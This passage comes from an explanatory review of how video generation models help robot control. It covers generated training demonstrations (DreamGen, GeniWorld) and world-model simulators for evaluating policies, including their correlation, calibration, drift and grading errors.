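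They have direct evidence for the first reason. They gave several video models 50 pictures of scenes for human hands and 50 of scenes for robots, each with an instruction. A GPT-based judge then decided whether each generated video followed its instruction.

| Video model | Human hands | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 (14 billion parameters) | 32% | 4% |
| Large Video Planner | 62% | 46% |
| Cosmos 3 (16 billion) | 44% | 32% |
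| Cosmos 3 (64 billion) | 70% | 78% |
| VPP2 (14 billion) | 80% | 90% |

DreamZero and VPP2 both start from Wan2.1, a general video generator trained on web video. In this test, 2 of Wan2.1's 50 videos showed the robot performing the requested action. Training on web video alone had therefore not taught it to predict what a robot should do, whatever it had learned about how things move. VPP2's improvement over Wan2.1 is too large to be chance, though its lead over the larger Cosmos 3 could be.

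That improvement came from further training on video of robots and people handling objects, with much more precise captions. A typical caption might be "put the cup in the box", which doesn't specify which hand moves, which cup it takes or how. Guo and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the movement, name the hand or gripper, identify the object by its appearance or position, and mention any camera movement. They also cut the video so that each clip showed one complete step, such as picking up the cup. When they instead used clips of a fixed length, which might end before the step did, the scores fell to 48% for hands and 42% for robots. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from matching each caption to a complete event.

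They then shortened the forecast to a fixed eight seconds for robots and distilled the video model to need only one pass. Finally, they added an action network. To protect what the video model had learned, they at first froze its main weights and adapted it only with LoRA. Computing the forecast and actions together takes about 0.22 seconds.

On ten kinds of task that a real two-armed robot had not practised, VPP2 succeeded 58.5% of the time, π0.5 40.0% and a 14-billion-parameter version of Fast-WAM 20.5%. Guo and colleagues trained π0.5 and Fast-WAM on the part of VPP2's data recorded on that type of robot, but VPP2 had also learned from data on other robots and people, so the gap can't be attributed to better forecasts alone.

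Models with similar scores on a standard simulation benchmark can perform very differently on new tasks. Cosmos Policy, Fast-WAM and VPP2 all succeeded more than 97% of the time on ordinary LIBERO tasks. On LIBERO-OOD, a variant that recombines the same objects, layouts and goals into new tasks, Cosmos Policy fell to 10.5% and Fast-WAM to 9.4%, while VPP2 succeeded 63.9% of the time. However, VPP2 did poorly with entirely new instructions. It succeeded 4% of the time on the part of the RoboDojo benchmark that tests these, compared with 31% for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra.

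A correct video forecast doesn't guarantee correct control. VPP2's videos followed the instruction in 90% of robot scenes, but its robot completed only 58.5% of its tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different tasks. VERA's real-arm test showed the same problem more clearly. *Action Images* (2026) calls this gap between video generalisation and policy generalisation a central bottleneck. To close it, the paper proposes representing actions as images, so that the video model can generate them without a separate action network. No representation of the video would be enough for tasks that depend on forces the video doesn't show.

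Measures of image quality are a poor guide to robot performance. SUAVE's three versions were indistinguishable on three standard measures of how closely predicted frames matched real ones, but the best robot score was more than twice the worst. As with Rhoda's measure, a small error at the gripper hardly affects these image-quality scores.

A swap test would show more directly whether a policy uses its forecast. Researchers could tell a robot to pick up the red cup but feed its action network the forecast for the blue one. Reaching for the blue cup would show that the forecast was guiding the robot. If the robot still took the red cup, the forecast would have had little influence on that choice, and any benefit from the video model would have to come from its features or its training.

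## Video models as sources of training data and as test environments

A video model can also generate recordings for training a separate robot policy, or serve as a simulator for testing that policy. The policy can be a VLA, so language-based policies can benefit from video pre-training too. Speed matters less than when the video model controls the robot, because the model doesn't have to generate training videos in real time.

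### DreamGen's generated demonstrations

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, describe an NVIDIA method for teaching a robot tasks that nobody has teleoperated. They started with 2,884 recordings of a GR1 humanoid picking up and placing objects in one laboratory, and then took four steps:

1. They fine-tuned the video generator Wan2.1 on the recordings, so that it learned what the robot looks like and how it moves. They used LoRA to limit how much the generator forgot of its web training.
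2. They gave the generator a photograph of a scene and an instruction, for example to iron a shirt, and it produced a video of the robot doing the task.
3. An inverse dynamics model, trained on the same recordings, estimated the actions between frames. The researchers call these estimates pseudo-actions, because no robot carried them out.
4. They trained a policy, NVIDIA's GR00T N1, on the videos and pseudo-actions. Generated videos come without joint readings, so they set those inputs to zero.

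For each of 14 tasks that went beyond picking and placing, the policy trained on 50 generated videos and no teleoperated recordings. It scored 43.2% on average, compared with 11.2% for the same policy trained on the pick-and-place recordings. On 13 tasks in unfamiliar places, the first scored 28.5% and the second 0%. The success rates Jang and colleagues report include partial credit. Picking up the bottle earns half a point in the pouring task, and bringing a lighter to the candle earns full marks for lighting it. Each policy had only ten trials per task.

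Even so, this is good evidence that a robot can learn new movements from general video. The robot recordings contained only picking and placing, so the generator must have learned what ironing or unrolling a mat looks like from its earlier training on web video.

But generated recordings were usually much less useful than real ones. In a separate test, the researchers gave GR00T N1 a few real demonstrations of each task, then added either generated videos or the rest of the real demonstrations.

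| Robot | Few real demonstrations | The same, plus generated videos | All real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, four tasks | 37% | 46% | 69% |
| Franka arm, three tasks | 23% | 37% | 57% |
| SO-100 arm, two tasks | 21% | 46% | 38% |

On the humanoid, 300 generated videos per task added 9 points, while 75 to 90 additional real demonstrations per task added 32. On the SO-100, generated videos added more than real demonstrations because of one task, playing tic-tac-toe.

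The difference was larger in RoboCasa's simulated kitchens. With 30 ordinary demonstrations of each of 24 tasks, the policy succeeded 17.4% of the time. Adding 240,000 generated recordings raised this to 23.3%, but adding just 1,680 ordinary demonstrations raised it to 32.1%. The generated recordings took 54 hours to make on 1,500 NVIDIA L40 GPUs, or about 20 minutes of GPU time per recording. They helped at every amount of ordinary data tested, so they can still be worthwhile where collecting more demonstrations is impractical.

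### GeniWorld and altered scenes

DreamGen's generator determines both how the robot moves and what happens to the objects. *GeniWorld* (Gu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Its software draws the commanded movement as a video of the robot alone, from the camera's position. A model based on Wan2.2 then predicts the whole scene, including how the objects respond.

Researchers recorded 25 demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as folding a towel, with a two-armed robot at a tidy table. They used image-editing models to change the opening image, for instance by replacing a bowl or adding a tablecloth, and GeniWorld generated video of what happened next. The robot's commands came either from existing recordings or from people teleoperating the virtual robot. This produced 130 demonstrations per task, which the researchers used to train π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA).

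| Test conditions | Real data only | With generated data |
|---|---|---|
| As in the recordings | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| Objects in new positions | 37.5% | 70.0% |
| Extra objects on the table | 33.8% | 72.5% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Different lighting | 30.0% | 52.5% |
| Average | 40.8% | 69.0% |

The average includes the unaltered scenes. In the four altered conditions alone, success doubled from about 33% to 66%. Each policy had 400 trials on the real robot, so the overall gain of 28 points has a margin of error of about 7 points.

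Gu and colleagues did not train a policy on 155 real demonstrations per task, so the test doesn't show how the generated data compares with the same amount of real data. Generating the data also required people to operate the virtual robot, and they could have recorded real demonstrations instead. Some of the gain may also come from the image-editing models, which supplied the new objects and backgrounds. Editing the images in the existing recordings, without generating new movement, would have been a useful control.

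### Testing a policy inside a video model

1X says that evaluating one humanoid policy in varied homes takes days to weeks. A world model can replace some of those trials. The policy receives a starting image and chooses its actions, and the world model generates the images that would follow. The policy then chooses its next actions based on those images, and the process repeats until the attempt ends. A person or another model grades the resulting video.

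Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) built such a simulator, *DreamDojo*, from NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos-Predict2.5. They first trained it on 44,711 hours of first-person human video, using latent actions in place of the missing commands, so that it learned the effects of each movement. They then replaced the latent actions with real commands and trained the model on recordings from the target robot. Finally, they distilled it into a causal model that needs 4 denoising steps instead of 35. This version generates 10.8 frames a second on one NVIDIA H100 processor, fast enough for a person to teleoperate a virtual robot live.

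To test the simulator, Gao and colleagues compared several saved versions of one fruit-packing policy in 20 scenes, with attempts of about 80 seconds each. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.995, but this result comes from one task and one family of policies.

1X's 2025 evaluation model predicts four seconds of video and whether a robot's attempt at a task will succeed. The company pre-trained it on web video, then trained it on its robots' successes and failures. The model's predictions became more accurate with more robot data. Even data from another task helped, raising prediction accuracy on a shelf task from 63% to 71%.

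A video model with modest accuracy can be enough to choose between robot policies. According to 1X, a model that is right 70% of the time will pick the better of two policies 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 points. If the model mislabels 30% of successes and 30% of failures, the measured difference shrinks to 6 points, but the better policy still tends to score higher. Picking it 90% of the time would then take about 230 simulated attempts per policy.

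Runway's evidence covers a wider range of policies. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) ran eight VLAs in Runway's world model and compared the scores with results from real Franka arms in RoboArena, a public benchmark. About ten people graded each of the 1,450 simulated attempts. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.95, but with only eight policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.99. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 with the same benchmark, based on 4,188 simulated attempts by eight policies.

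### Correlation and calibration

A correlation near 1 means that the simulated scores lie close to some rising straight line when plotted against the real ones. It doesn't mean that the two are equal, which is a matter of calibration. The figures in this example are invented:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 80% |
| D | 80% | 90% |

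Each simulated score is 50 points plus half the real score, so the correlation is 1 and the simulator ranks the policies correctly. But it overstates success by 25 points on average. A company that requires a 75% success rate and relies on the simulator would approve policy C, whose real success rate is 60%.

Video-model simulators can overestimate or underestimate how often a policy succeeds. Gao and colleagues report that success rates in DreamDojo are often too high. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested eight policies in a Google DeepMind simulator based on the video generator Veo 2. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but gave them lower success rates than they achieved on real robots. A developer therefore needs real trials to learn how to correct a particular simulator, and the correction may not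 hold for a new task. Chen, Leavitt and colleagues acknowledge that Runway's study tested only the ranking.

*DreamTrue* (2026) measured such errors across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The scores from a baseline world model followed the line y = 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the true success rate and y the predicted one. A policy that succeeded 10% of the time would score about 18%, because the model often showed failed grasps as successes. An improved model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. The true rates came from a conventional simulator, so errors on real robots could be larger.

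Even the ranking can contain a sizeable mistake. Runway reports a mean maximum rank violation of 0.033. This is the average, across policies, of the largest difference in real performance between each policy and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. With eight policies, an average of 0.033 could still include a misordered pair whose real performance differs by 13 points. Chen, Leavitt and colleagues say that only policies with similar performance changed places.

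Calibration matters less if the aim is to discover dangerous behaviour. Choromanski and colleagues generated a scene with scissors lying on an open laptop and told the simulated robot to close the laptop. The robot closed it on the scissors, and a real robot did the same when they recreated the scene with props.

### Invented contacts, drift and unfamiliar actions

As with Cosmos Policy, world models trained on too few failures are often too optimistic. 1X found that when the training data had no failures, objects in the generated video shifted into positions that made them easier to grasp. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a case in which a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the world model showed a clean grasp and lift. In the Veo simulator, an object once appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

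In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a real Franka arm to measure how often a world model predicts success for actions that fail. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. A world model fine-tuned only on successes predicted an outcome closer to success than to failure for 27 of 30 failed attempts. After training on altered attempts with known outcomes, it made this error for 10 of 30.

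The two groups' findings differ on which failures are most useful. 1X got the best results from the failures of its own policies. Xu and colleagues found, in simulation, that a model learned to separate success from failure much better from altered demonstrations than from an equal number of policy failures. One possible reason is that an altered demonstration shows how a different action from the same starting point changes the outcome.

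A model can also come to predict success less often without becoming more accurate. On LIBERO's long tasks, the retrained model of Xu and colleagues wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of failed attempts, but it predicted failure for 99% of successful ones.

Small errors accumulate over a long attempt because the model generates each new image from its earlier ones. 1X saw this most clearly in walking, where errors in the position of the robot's legs added up with each step. The Veo simulator was limited to eight seconds and Runway's to 30. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models and found that following the robot's actions accurately over a long attempt mattered more than realistic images. Each complete attempt joined 20 to 30 generated segments. If each segment had an independent 2% chance of a serious error, only about 60% of 25-segment attempts would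 have no serious errors.

World models also do badly with actions or objects unlike those in their training data. DreamDojo simulates slapping and fast waving poorly, and 1X's model treated an air fryer and its tray as a single object until 1X trained it on more recordings of the task. This is a serious weakness in a test environment, because a poor policy is more likely than a good one to take unusual actions.

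Automatic grading can add errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that a vision-language model graded more leniently than people and sometimes gave high marks to videos in which almost nothing changed.

### How much comes from general video

Like the systems that control robots directly, all these world models trained on robot data. This training made a large difference in DreamGen, as it did in VPP2. According to an automatic grader, Wan2.1 produced no videos that correctly showed the GR1 humanoid doing a new kind of task before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on recordings of the robot, it did so for 72% of instructions.

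In DreamDojo, Gao and colleagues compared models with and without pre-training on human video. All of them started from Cosmos-Predict2.5 and finished training on the same robot data. When pre-training used latent actions, which represent the movement behind each change in the video, it reduced the squared error in the predicted pixels by roughly 7% to 9% on two tests. Without latent actions, it reduced the error by about 5% on one test and slightly increased it on the other. Learning which movement caused a change was therefore more useful than only predicting what happens next.

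In a separate comparison on unfamiliar scenes, people preferred the physics in videos from the smaller DreamDojo model 62.5% of the time over videos from a model trained without the human video. But Gao and colleagues did not test whether the human video made simulated success rates more accurate, which matters most for evaluation. Both models had also already learned from general video, so the comparison does not measure the value of that earlier stage.

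Runway cites its correlation of 0.95 in support of its bet that the best policies will learn from video. The result shows that a video model also trained on robot data can rank policies well. To show that general video was responsible for this result, Runway would need to run the same test with a world model trained only on the robot data.
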